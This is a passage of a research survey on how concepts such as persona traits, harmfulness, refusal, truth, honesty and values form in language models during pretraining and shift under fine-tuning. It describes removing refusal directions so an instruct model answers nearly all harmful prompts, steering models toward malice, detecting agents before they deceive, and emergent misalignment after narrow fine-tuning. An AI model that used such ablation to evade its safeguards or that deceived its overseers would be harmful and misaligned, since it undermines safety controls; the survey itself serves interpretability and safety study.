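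1. Write five pairs of character descriptions, one giving Alex the trait and the other its opposite. Combine them with 20 situations, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
2. Let the checkpoint continue each text for up to 64 tokens.
3. Have another model, GPT-4.1-mini, score every continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence. Keep those that score above 50 on both.
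4. Average the activations over the generated tokens, and subtract the mean for the opposite character from the mean for the trait.

To test a vector, they gave the model 20 other situations with no character description and sampled ten continuations of each, with and without steering. They measured the effect as the rise in the average trait score under steering. For most traits, they added the vector at layer 16, scaled to 0.5 times the length of a typical activation. For humour, they added it at layer 20, scaled to 0.3 times that typical length.

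Moskvoretskii and colleagues sampled 17 checkpoints, starting at 4.2 billion tokens. The earliest ones could not write coherently enough, or in character, to give a vector. The first vectors appeared at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining, and the evil vector already steered the model about as strongly then as it ever would. When given the start of a sentence about how Alex deals with business competitors, the steered model at 21 billion tokens had him kill them, while the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. The humour vector developed much more slowly and barely worked by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because malice is simple and common online while humour takes more skill, but they didn't test this against the training data.

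The onset partly reflects a limit of the method. A checkpoint that can't write in character gives no vector, whatever its activations contain, so the concept may have formed earlier. Because every vector depends on successful prompting, this design also can't detect a trait that steering could produce before prompting could. Once a vector existed, though, the share of continuations that passed the filter did not predict how well the vector steered.

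Two controls make the early result more convincing. One was a random direction of the same length as the real vector, and the other was a vector recomputed after randomly flipping the trait labels. Across five checkpoints and three seeds, the real vectors had three to ten times the effect of either control. For sycophancy, the real vector raised the score by as much as 42.5 points, while the controls mostly lowered it.

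The scores are less certain. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91% of the time, but this was measured only on pairs where it had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. In one example from 21 billion tokens into training, a manager asks Alex whether a plainly bad new process is an improvement. The steered continuation scored 79 for sycophancy because it describes happy clients who love Alex, although he never gives an opinion. In the unsteered continuation, he says the process is probably a good thing, which is arguably more sycophantic. The early onset is therefore easier to believe for evil than for sycophancy.

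### Steering with a direction that is still moving

At the first usable checkpoint, the persona vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final pretraining versions, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. The cosine then rose steadily, and the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints came early in training. The curves don't show exactly when the vectors stabilised, because the study has no noise threshold.

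Geometry may explain how such an early vector can steer the finished model. A steering vector of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction has a component of 0.15 along that direction and one of 0.48 at right angles to it. If the second component has little effect, the early vector acts as a weaker version of the final vector. That would fit the finding that vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects on the Instruct model.

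Different directions can also produce the same trait within a single checkpoint. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from the final pretraining checkpoint, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector raised the evil score in all three kinds of text, and eight of the nine increases were statistically significant. Changing the prompt style moved the vector almost as far as most of pretraining did, so a low cosine between checkpoints doesn't necessarily mean the model has replaced the concept.

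Some of the movement may come from the continuations rather than the model's representation. Each checkpoint wrote its own continuations, and their content changed. Sadism became more common in the evil texts early in training, and sycophantic characters became more direct. Early checkpoints also had fewer usable continuations, which makes their vectors noisier and lowers the cosine further.

### From the base model to the finished assistant

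Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added the pretraining vectors to Olmo 3 after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Vectors from the first 100 billion tokens still worked on the final Instruct model. SFT reduced the effect only for impoliteness. DPO reduced the effects for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further.

The response to the evil vector rose at SFT. The researchers attribute this to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models, but that can't explain the rise when the vector comes from a base checkpoint. The change from the base model to SFT is hard to interpret because the post-trained models used a chat format and separately tuned steering strengths. The drop from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem.

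A weaker response to the evil vector is also a narrow kind of safety. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* found that safety-related values in the same Instruct model rose during SFT and fell during DPO, mostly because the model became less inclined to refuse. DPO could have made the model both more willing to answer and harder to steer towards malice.

The replication on Apertus-8B, which has a different tokenizer, data mix and training recipe, only partly confirms the Olmo results. The vectors already worked at Apertus's first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, so they must have started working earlier, but how much earlier is unknown. They also changed less than in Olmo, as expected when the first available checkpoint comes later in training. Humour was easier to steer than in Olmo, and post-training suppressed most traits less.

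Evil was the exception, because vectors from before about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens could steer the Apertus base model but had almost no effect on Apertus Instruct. Early evil vectors did work in Olmo Instruct, but the researchers used a steering strength of 0.55 there and only 0.3 in Apertus Instruct, so a higher strength might have worked in Apertus too. The evil curve for Apertus pretraining also combines two strengths, 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterwards, so a jump at that point may come from the change in strength.

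### Two onsets in the same model

At 4.2 million tokens per step, both sets of results fit on one scale.

| Event in Olmo 3 7B | Step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evil vector steers its own checkpoint | about 3,000 | 13 billion |
| Sycophantic and impolite vectors steer easily, humorous weakly | by 5,000 | 21 billion |
| Frozen harm direction still ranks prompts after post-training | about 80,000 | 340 billion |
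| Harm direction reliably changes refusals in the Instruct model | by 100,000 | 420 billion |

Converting steps to tokens needs some care because the sources disagree. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* puts the main stage at about 10 trillion tokens, which would mean 7 million per step. The persona study reports 21 billion tokens at step 5,000, or about 4.2 million per step, and the developer's total of 5.9 trillion fits this lower figure.

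The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 32. Part of the difference comes from the target, since one test steered the checkpoint itself and the other steered the Instruct model. But persona vectors from the first 100 billion tokens, before about step 24,000, also worked on the Instruct model, so a large gap remains. The choice of layer is an unlikely cause, since the tests used neighbouring layers, 15 for harm and 16 for evil. Scaling can't be the whole explanation either, because Maruyama and Pace's earliest directions gave no reliable control even when scaled to the size of the activations.

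The way the directions are extracted is a better candidate explanation. At early checkpoints, the harm direction mostly reflects differences in wording between its two datasets. Adding it while the model writes an answer may disrupt the text without making the request seem more harmful. A persona vector compares the model's own continuations of the same situations, after the filter has removed incoherent and out-of-character ones. It also comes from activations recorded while the model was producing the trait, which is the behaviour steering is meant to cause.

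The outcomes also differ in difficulty. A vector can raise the evil score just by making malicious content more likely in a short story. To change the refusal rate, a direction must affect a decision that the model learned mostly in post-training and that depends on more than harmfulness. The criteria were also unequal, since a significant average rise is easier to achieve than predictable control.

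The two dates therefore don't show that Olmo learned malice before harmfulness. A fair comparison would extract a harm direction from matched, filtered continuations at the persona study's checkpoints. It would then add the harm and persona directions to the Instruct model at the same relative strength and record malice and refusals for each.

### How a truth direction could form

Many language models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones, even though nobody labels the training text as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this direction forms because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked both events as certainly false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the rate expected if the events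 were independent. A model can therefore predict the next statement better if it represents whether earlier statements were false.

They tested the idea on sequences of four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading reduces the model's loss on the last token by

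H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The entropy of a sequence's truth label is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so a model gains little from tracking truth in mostly accurate text.

The model first has to memorise the facts, so that "France" leads it to predict "Paris". It can then compare its prediction with what the text says. In the simplest version of the solution, combining the vectors for the subject and attribute adds this signal to the activation:

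s = β(predicted attribute − stated attribute) + α(subject that fits the stated attribute − stated subject).

For "France, Paris", both bracketed terms are zero. For "France, Rome", the signal is β(Paris − Rome) + α(Italy − France). A false statement therefore produces a longer vector, but the direction of the extra part depends on the statement, so no single linear probe can detect falsehood yet.

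Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard length, solves this problem. Suppose every activation has a fixed component of 1, and s, at right angles to it, has length 0 for a true statement and 2 for a false one. The total lengths are then 1 and √5. After rescaling to length 1, the fixed component is 1 for the true statement and 0.45 for the false one, so a probe can separate true from false statements with one threshold. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a true statement and less confident after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, a linear truth direction exists with this normalisation but not without it.

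A one-layer transformer trained on 99% true sequences memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. A linear truth code appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches. Truth began to affect the output at roughly the same time, as the model started to lower its confidence after false statements. The code formed later with 99.9% true sequences, and never formed in this transformer with only true ones.

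Small transformers with two, five or nine layers showed the same order when trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. The researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the experiment shows that this pairing is enough to produce a truth direction, but not that ordinary web text contains enough such pairing.

### What pretrained models show about truth

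The fully trained Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. It assigned the correct completion of a factual statement a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. These tests show that the direction affects a trained model's predictions, but not when it formed.

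Ravfogel and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B checkpoints, using prompts in which the statements before the last one were either all true or all false. They tested whether a probe could distinguish the two contexts. The third column shows how much the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, increased when the earlier statements were false.

| Step | Correct completions | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
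|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here. Correct completions reached half their final level by about step 5,000, and the probe was halfway from chance to its final score by step 10,000. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest the phases overlap because a real model keeps being trained on new facts, so it never finishes memorising before the truth code starts to form.

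The output also seems to change at least as early as the probe can detect the direction. At step 3,000 the extra entropy was 42% of its final value, while the probe's score had risen only about a quarter of the way from chance to its final value. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a probe succeeds first, but the probe scores are noisy. The probe scored 0.38 on the untrained network, where chance is 0.5, and within the last 23,000 steps its score fell from 0.84 to 0.78 and recovered.

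Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that layer normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the direction develops gradually over many layers. Co-occurrence could still be why it forms, even if the mechanism in large models differs from the one in the toy model.

A truth probe may also detect something simpler than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes from layer 4 onward separated true from false sentences of this kind almost perfectly. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. They ranked almost every false sentence above the true ones, as they would if they only detected whether the city and country belonged together. Probes from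 the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

True and false arithmetic statements became separable only in later layers, because the model must first compute the answer. A study that tracked one early layer through training, using only affirmative facts, could therefore mistake the point when the model learns to associate cities with countries for the point when a truth direction forms. Adding negated statements and reporting several layers would guard against this.

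### Honesty is a separate concept

Honesty differs from truth because it depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour, for example, is being honest. A probe that classifies statements the model reads as true or false therefore can't show whether the model says what it believes. The truth code in Ravfogel and colleagues' theory lies between truth and honesty, since it tracks whether the source of a text has been reliable so far.

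Evidence about honesty itself comes mostly from finished models. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) recorded the activations of AI agents before the step at which they acted honestly or deceptively. A detector predicted the outcome with an AUROC of at least 0.849 at every tested distance from that step, and reached 0.904 even without the last seven steps before the decision. Detectors trained at one distance mostly worked at others. The activations therefore contain information about deception before it happens, but if some situations lead agents to deceive more often, part of that information could be about the situation. The study did not follow the signal through training.

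*AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested honesty steering on several post-training stages of Olmo 3 7B. In the Instruct branch, its steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. In the Think branch, which learns to write out its reasoning, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4. Post-training doesn't always make honesty harder to steer. The branches may differ because Instruct trained on explicit safety data and Think mainly on problems with checkable answers, but the comparison can't isolate that cause.

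Results from pretraining are less direct. Qian and colleagues added a truthfulness direction from a pretraining checkpoint to the SFT version of the original OLMo 7B. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, rose from 47% to 67%, while the share of informative answers fell only from 98% to 96%. More accurate answers are not necessarily more honest, because a model can repeat a misconception it cannot recognise as false.

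Sycophancy is the trait in the persona study closest to dishonesty, since its definition includes telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true. But the sycophancy vector describes how a character called Alex behaves in a story. It shows that the model can represent an insincere person after 13 to 21 billion tokens, but it does not show when the model begins to represent its own insincerity.

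### Emotions that appear before steering works

The researchers found that steering Crystal towards anger began to work about 68% of the way through training. They also tracked five other emotions. They gave the model short scenarios, such as someone cutting in line, each followed by a prompt for the intensity of the emotion. They recorded the last token's activation, subtracted the activation for a scenario about another emotion, and repeated this over many pairs. For the emotion's direction, they used the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which the differences varied most. To steer the model, they added 40 times this vector to each of the top ten layers.

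Fear became steerable early, like anger. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and only weakly. Prompts could already produce angry text at earlier checkpoints, so the researchers conclude that a model can represent an emotion well before steering can make the model express it.

The activations give more limited support. She and colleagues measured how strongly each direction lined up with the activations for new scenarios. Before 48% of training, the anger direction looked like noise at every layer. After 68%, the alignment scores in the upper layers exceeded 0.8. The linear direction may therefore have existed without being usable, but for at most about a fifth of training. Before the 48% point, the model could express anger when prompted, but this method found no direction for it. The method may have missed one, because the content of the scenarios could cause the largest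 variation between early activations. Probes trained on labelled examples would help settle this.

The date when steering begins to work is also uncertain. The steering vector had the same absolute size at every checkpoint, so its strength relative to the activations would have changed if they grew or shrank. ChatGPT rated the answers against the final chat model's steered output, which counted as 10 out of 10, and this may have favoured late checkpoints. The researchers also saw the cosine between directions drop suddenly near the onset of steering. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so unless the analysis fixes it, the cosine can jump from 1 to −1 even when the axis hasn't moved.

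A test with correct answers avoids the problem with ratings. The researchers built directions from right and wrong answers to four multiple-choice benchmarks and steered the model towards the right answers. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it later. On the two ARC benchmarks, which test science and common-sense questions, it raised accuracy only at the final checkpoint.

Anger began to affect outputs at 68% of training and evil at 0.22%, which are difficult to reconcile if both dates reflect how language models learn in general. However, the methods differ in almost every respect. Crystal answered as an assistant and was steered with a fixed push in ten layers, using directions taken from scenarios it had read. Olmo continued stories and was steered with a scaled push in one layer, using directions taken from its own writing. Until someone applies one method to both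 models, the late date for anger is weak evidence that steerability generally lags behind representation.

One control from later work would help with such comparisons. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered OLMo-2-32B along a direction for pleasant or unpleasant feeling after pretraining, SFT, DPO and the final stage. Computing a separate vector for each stage left the pattern across stages essentially unchanged, so the differences between stages came from how the models responded, not from a vector that no longer fitted the model.

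### Keeping only what the predictions need

Steering tests one direction at a time, and someone has to choose it. Bernas and colleagues instead looked for any set of components that is sufficient for the model's predictions. They did this at eight checkpoints and six layers in each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B. At each layer and checkpoint, the test has three steps:

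1. Break the activations into components. In a layer with 1,024 columns, the method allows about 513 of them.
2. Give each component a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights on one set of texts to minimise *loss(z) + λ · Σ zᵢ*. The second term penalises keeping components.
3. Rebuild the activations of new texts from the weighted components, put them back into the model and measure how its predictions change.

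The loss depends on what the weights are meant to preserve. One version preserves the activations, and another preserves what a simple translator can decode from them through the model's own output layer. A third, called downstream preservation, preserves the probabilities that the rest of the model computes from them. The table gives medians across the seven models. An error of 1 means the rebuilt activations are no more accurate than the average activation would be.

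| What the weights preserve | Components kept | Activation error | Accuracy lost on the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
| What the translator reads | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 points |
| The model's predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |

In the layer with 513 components, 6.6% is equivalent to keeping about 34 of them. To explain why the predictions survive, Bernas and colleagues show that, for small errors,

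change in predictions ≈ ½ · sensitivity · squared activation error,

where the sensitivity depends on the direction of the error. A large error does little damage in directions that later layers barely use. Dividing the change in predictions by the activation error suggests that the error left by the downstream weights was only about half as damaging per unit as the error left by the reconstruction weights. That is a rough estimate, since the formula need not hold for errors this large. It suggests that much of the result comes from the model's general tolerance of errors, and only part from a clever choice of components.

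Whole-space similarity can also fall when nothing that affects the output has changed. This is the reverse of the deletion example, where CKA stayed near 1 after harm had disappeared. Suppose the later layers use only harm, and training removes topic from the four-prompt activations, changing (10t, h) to (0, h). The output doesn't change. The activation error is 400/404, or 0.99, close to the 0.959 in the table. Linear CKA falls to 0.01, so someone using it to date stabilisation would see an almost complete reorganisation.

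In each model, however, components with more activation energy also tended to affect the loss more, with typical rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.96. The strong directions that dominate CKA therefore often matter for predicting ordinary text. A safety concept can still be an exception, especially if it affects only a few predictions, such as the first words of a refusal.

The 6.6% depends on the penalty λ, because a stronger penalty would keep fewer components and allow more damage. Bernas and colleagues used the same λ for every target, although the losses measure different things, so the ratio between 73% and 6.6% is specific to that setting. They also scored only one predicted token per text, which is weak evidence about whether a long answer would survive.

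The method doesn't yet show when named concepts emerge, because the components have no labels and the researchers did not match them across checkpoints. The rebuilt activations changed predictions more at later checkpoints in Pythia and OLMo, but less in EuroBERT-210M, a model that fills in missing words. To find when the concept of harmfulness emerges, one could run the test on matched harmful and harmless prompts, preserve only the difference between the model's responses to them, and check whether the components that suffice at one checkpoint still suffice at the next.

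## What fine-tuning changes in concepts learned earlier

Fine-tuning can change how a model uses a concept while leaving the concept's direction almost unchanged. It can also produce a working direction for a behaviour that the base model barely had. Both have happened in the same models, so a finding that one safety concept stabilised in pretraining may not hold for another.

### Comparing a base model with its descendants

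The base and chat models should receive the same prompts, but this is complicated by the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. If only the chat model gets the template, the two models' directions may differ because of the extra tokens. If both get it, the base model is processing unfamiliar text. The safest option is to compute four directions, one for each model with and without the template. The cosine similarity between the base model's two directions then shows how much the template alone changes the direction.

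Transfer tests should run both ways. Forward transfer applies the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model to see whether that model still uses what it learned in pretraining. Backward transfer applies the fine-tuned model's direction to the base model to see whether the base model could already respond to it. Truth can serve as the control concept when testing refusal.

Comparing a concept's direction between two models also requires knowing how much that direction varies with the prompts used to compute it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) estimated this variation for the refusal direction by resampling the prompts. Directions from different samples had cosines above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models. A cosine of 0.75 between base and chat model would therefore indicate a real change in Llama, but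 in those Qwen layers it could result from the choice of prompts alone.

### Facts, truth and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The Llama SFT model is the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, while the Instruct model is Meta's. The two were trained separately from the same base model, so a difference between them can't be attributed to DPO or any other single stage.

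The first experiment located where the models store facts. The researchers ran a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" and saved its activations. They then ran "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced one activation with its counterpart from the true statement. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that layer and token carried the relevant knowledge. Repeating this at every layer and token gave a map for each model. In Llama, the base and Instruct maps had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, and the SFT results were almost the same. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set the weaker half of each map's scale to zero, which hides small differences. Some single entries still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

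Activations moved from the base model into the post-trained models almost always worked, but activations moved in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones.

For truth, they computed a difference-of-means direction from five sets of true and false statements and tested it as a probe on a sixth. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, in the post-trained Llama models.

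| Test statements | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

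The frozen base probe was more accurate than the model's own probe in eight of the twelve comparisons. On Mistral Instruct, its accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 4.7 points higher.

The base models' directions steered the fine-tuned models about as well as the fine-tuned models' own directions did. Du and colleagues scored steering by how far it moved a model from its original answer towards complete confidence in the opposite one, with 1 meaning all the way. On statements about cities, the Llama Instruct model scored 0.88 with its own direction and 0.90 with the base model's. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 across the Llama and Mistral comparisons.

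This is good evidence that post-training preserved something that separates true from false statements. But none of the six test sets consists of negated statements, so what it preserved may partly be the simpler association between cities and countries that Poulis and colleagues found.

Du and colleagues also asked why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence. They examined ten "entropy neurons" in the last layer of each model. These neurons have large output weights but little effect on which token ranks first, so they can adjust confidence without changing the answer. Base and post-trained models shared eight to ten of them, with nearly identical weight statistics. The researchers conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But they compared the neurons' weights, not their activity, so the neurons could still fire more strongly after post-training.

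### Why refusal directions transfer less well

The researchers computed each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They removed the direction from all layers while the model read and answered 100 other harmful prompts, and added it while the model processed 100 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each Llama model then refused.

| Model | Direction used | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
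|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21 | 1 |
| Base | Its own | 17 | 59 |
| SFT | None | 99 | 1 |
| SFT | Its own | 79 | 100 |
| SFT | Base model's | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | None | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | Its own | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | SFT model's | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Base model's | 95 | 8 |

The base direction had a very low cosine similarity with both later directions, and removing it barely reduced refusals. But adding it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues call this an abnormal case and suggest that the SFT model is easier to push towards refusing.

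Geometry may be part of the explanation. Let c be the cosine between the base direction and the direction the fine-tuned model uses. Adding a push of length L along the base direction produces a push of cL along the one that matters. Removing the base direction from an activation with component a along the one that matters leaves

a(1 − c²),

provided the rest of the activation has no component along the base direction. With c = 0.3, the added push keeps 30% of its strength, but removal takes away only 9% of the refusal signal. A poorly aligned direction can therefore trigger refusals even if removing it does almost nothing. Researchers who test only removal could wrongly conclude that nothing transferred. This doesn't explain why adding the base direction failed on the Instruct model, though.

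Results from the other model families only partly support the general conclusion that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to chat models. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base direction lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 98% to 87%, while removing the chat model's own direction eliminated them. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, however, removing the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, compared with 4% for the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues also count the Qwen result as a failure to transfer, although most of the effect did transfer.

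Differences in how the directions were extracted may also matter. Each direction came from the token position that worked best for that model. In Llama, this was the fourth token from the end for the base model, the second from the end for SFT and the last for Instruct. The templates also differed. Token position could therefore explain some of the low cosine similarity. It can't be the whole explanation, because the last token was used for both Gemma models and the direction still transferred poorly.

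Refusal directions transfer better backwards, from the chat model to its base model, than forwards. Du and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Connor Kissane and colleagues that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. The base model can therefore already respond to a refusal direction, although comparing harmful and harmless prompts in that model doesn't reliably find it. This is the opposite of the result for facts, where activations transferred forwards but often not backwards.

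### When Olmo acquires its values

*Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the work in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, measures behaviour instead of directions. It evaluates Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at five successive points in training: the base model, and then after a first round of SFT for the reasoning model Think, a second round for Instruct, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The test has 43,960 queries, each of which implicitly pits two of 265 values against each other. A judge model rates how strongly Olmo's answer favours each value, from 0 to 6, and the value with the higher rating wins. A Bradley–Terry model, similar to the formula behind chess ratings, then finds the scores s that best fit all the wins:

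P(value a beats value b) = exp(sₐ) / (exp(sₐ) + exp(s_b)).

Because the scores are relative, a value can drop in the ranking simply because others have risen.

The ranking changed most during the Instruct round of SFT and DPO. It changed less in the Think round and least in reinforcement learning, possibly because Olmo's reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" rose during SFT, which included explicit safety data. During DPO they fell again while values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation" rose, and safety ranked low in the final model.

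Most of the change during DPO came from Olmo simply refusing less. For many values, the answer that favours the value most is a refusal. For instance, a model can favour "intellectual property rights" by declining a request. A model that refuses less will therefore score lower on many values at once, even if it handles other requests as before.

To reduce this confound, the researchers built a second test from queries and sample answers without refusals. Value changes on this test followed the same pattern, but less closely. Refusal therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, and a broader preference for caution may connect these values.

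The researchers also tried to predict the DPO changes from the training data alone. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. They then averaged these differences and took the dot product of the average with each value's direction. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. But the value directions share a large common component, so the method may mostly have predicted the fall in refusals. This would also be a problem when tracking the directions through training, because the results for the 265 directions would not be independent.

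Training Olmo's SFT version on preference pairs chosen for harmlessness made it less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than those it would have written itself. Reversing the preferences in a sample of Olmo's own DPO data raised the high-refusal values and changed the ranking more than the original preferences did. Strengthening what SFT taught seems easier than undoing it.

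Safety also falls during DPO in OLMo 2 7B. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refuses after SFT and answers after DPO. The fall isn't inevitable, though. *Value Drifts* (2025) applied DPO and two other preference methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, using two popular datasets, and the model's stances on topics such as abortion barely changed. The contrast with Olmo could be due to different preference data or different tests, since a model's stance on abortion depends much less on whether it refuses than its safety score does.

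Some biases from pretraining also survive training on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* studied models trained to score answers. It found that the relative scores they gave to agency (roughly, achievement and independence) and communion (connection with others) depended on the language model they started from. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data.

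### Following a concept within a fine-tuning run

Measuring a concept repeatedly during fine-tuning can show when it changes, which comparing finished models can't. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recomputed the refusal direction during ten epochs (complete passes through the data) of fine-tuning on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. At every layer, they measured its cosine similarity to the direction before fine-tuning. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, the direction drifted throughout, but most sharply early on, with a pronounced shift after one epoch. Drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

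They then tested whether this drift makes models less safe. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever an activation's component along the original refusal direction changes:

total loss = ordinary loss + α · change in that component.

An α of 0.1 or 0.2 typically reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting the new task. Values of 1 or 2 made the model even safer but limited what it learned. The researchers take this as strong support for drift as a cause of unsafe behaviour. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the penalty also directly preserves how strongly activations express the original direction. That alone might preserve refusals, even if rotation were harmless.

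*RefusalGuard* (2026) separates these possibilities by asking whether harmful prompts have moved away from the region that produces refusals, or whether the region itself has changed. It describes the region using k perpendicular unit directions instead of one. If B₀ and Bₜ hold those directions at the start and at a later checkpoint, the change in the region is

drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖∗ / k.

The nuclear norm here is the sum of the cosines between the two sets of directions after the best matching. Drift is 0 if both sets span the same space, even if the directions have rotated within it. If each set has two directions, and one stays the same while a perpendicular direction replaces the other, drift is 0.5.

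Neither measure shows whether the model still relies on the directions. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore records three things at each checkpoint: the length of the refusal direction, its cosine similarity with the original, and how much refusals fall when the researchers remove that checkpoint's own direction. The layer and token position stay fixed. Together, these measurements distinguish a direction that rotates but remains in use from one that keeps its orientation while the model stops relying on it.

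Behaviour can also change late in a run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Each run had 40 steps, with a checkpoint about every five. On average, models had completed 93% of their learning on the narrow task before broader misalignment appeared. In two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint without misalignment was at step 8, when the models had learned 93% and 100% of the task. In a run that started from the base version, the last such checkpoint was at step 36. For five of the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

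A nearly flat task score therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning has finished changing the model. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether a direction inside the model rotated beforehand. The early drift of the refusal direction doesn't answer this either, because that experiment used a different task and each epoch is a full pass through the data.

### CKA before and after further training

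In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) provide a useful test of what a whole-layer score shows about fine-tuning. They continued training Llama-3-8B on scientific abstracts, news, YouTube comments, or a mixture of all three. Some models saw extra copies of sentences with a noun, verb or adjective replaced by a related word, such as "trainer" for "coach". Matched control models saw the original sentences repeated instead.

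The table gives the final-layer CKA between the original model and models whose replacements were broader terms, averaged over the four sets of texts.

| Training text | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences repeated | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| Replacements from a language model | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.743 |
| Replacements from a dictionary | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.728 |

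Averaged over all three rows, CKA was lowest for models trained on all three word types (0.743) and highest for verbs (0.810). Iyer and Shani attribute the difference to the type of word replaced, but CKA also varies between columns in the first row, where the controls had no replacements. The controls' average CKA with the original model was 0.796, against 0.773 with dictionary replacements, so about 90% of the drop from 1 occurred without any replacement. A comparison of a model before and after safety training needs the same kind of control, trained on a similar amount of text without the safety content.

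CKA also predicted performance poorly. Replacing verbs changed the models least, yet it gave the best average accuracy on seven classification tasks in six of eight settings. Replacing all three types changed the model most and brought no consistent benefit. Models further from the original tended to fit their training text better and predict other text worse, but both relationships were weak, with absolute rank correlations of 0.38 and 0.35.

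A single score for the last layer also doesn't show where in the network the change occurred. Probes for parts of speech gave some indication, because after further training their accuracy rose by about 1.5 points at the last layer, including in the control models, but didn't rise in the first few layers.

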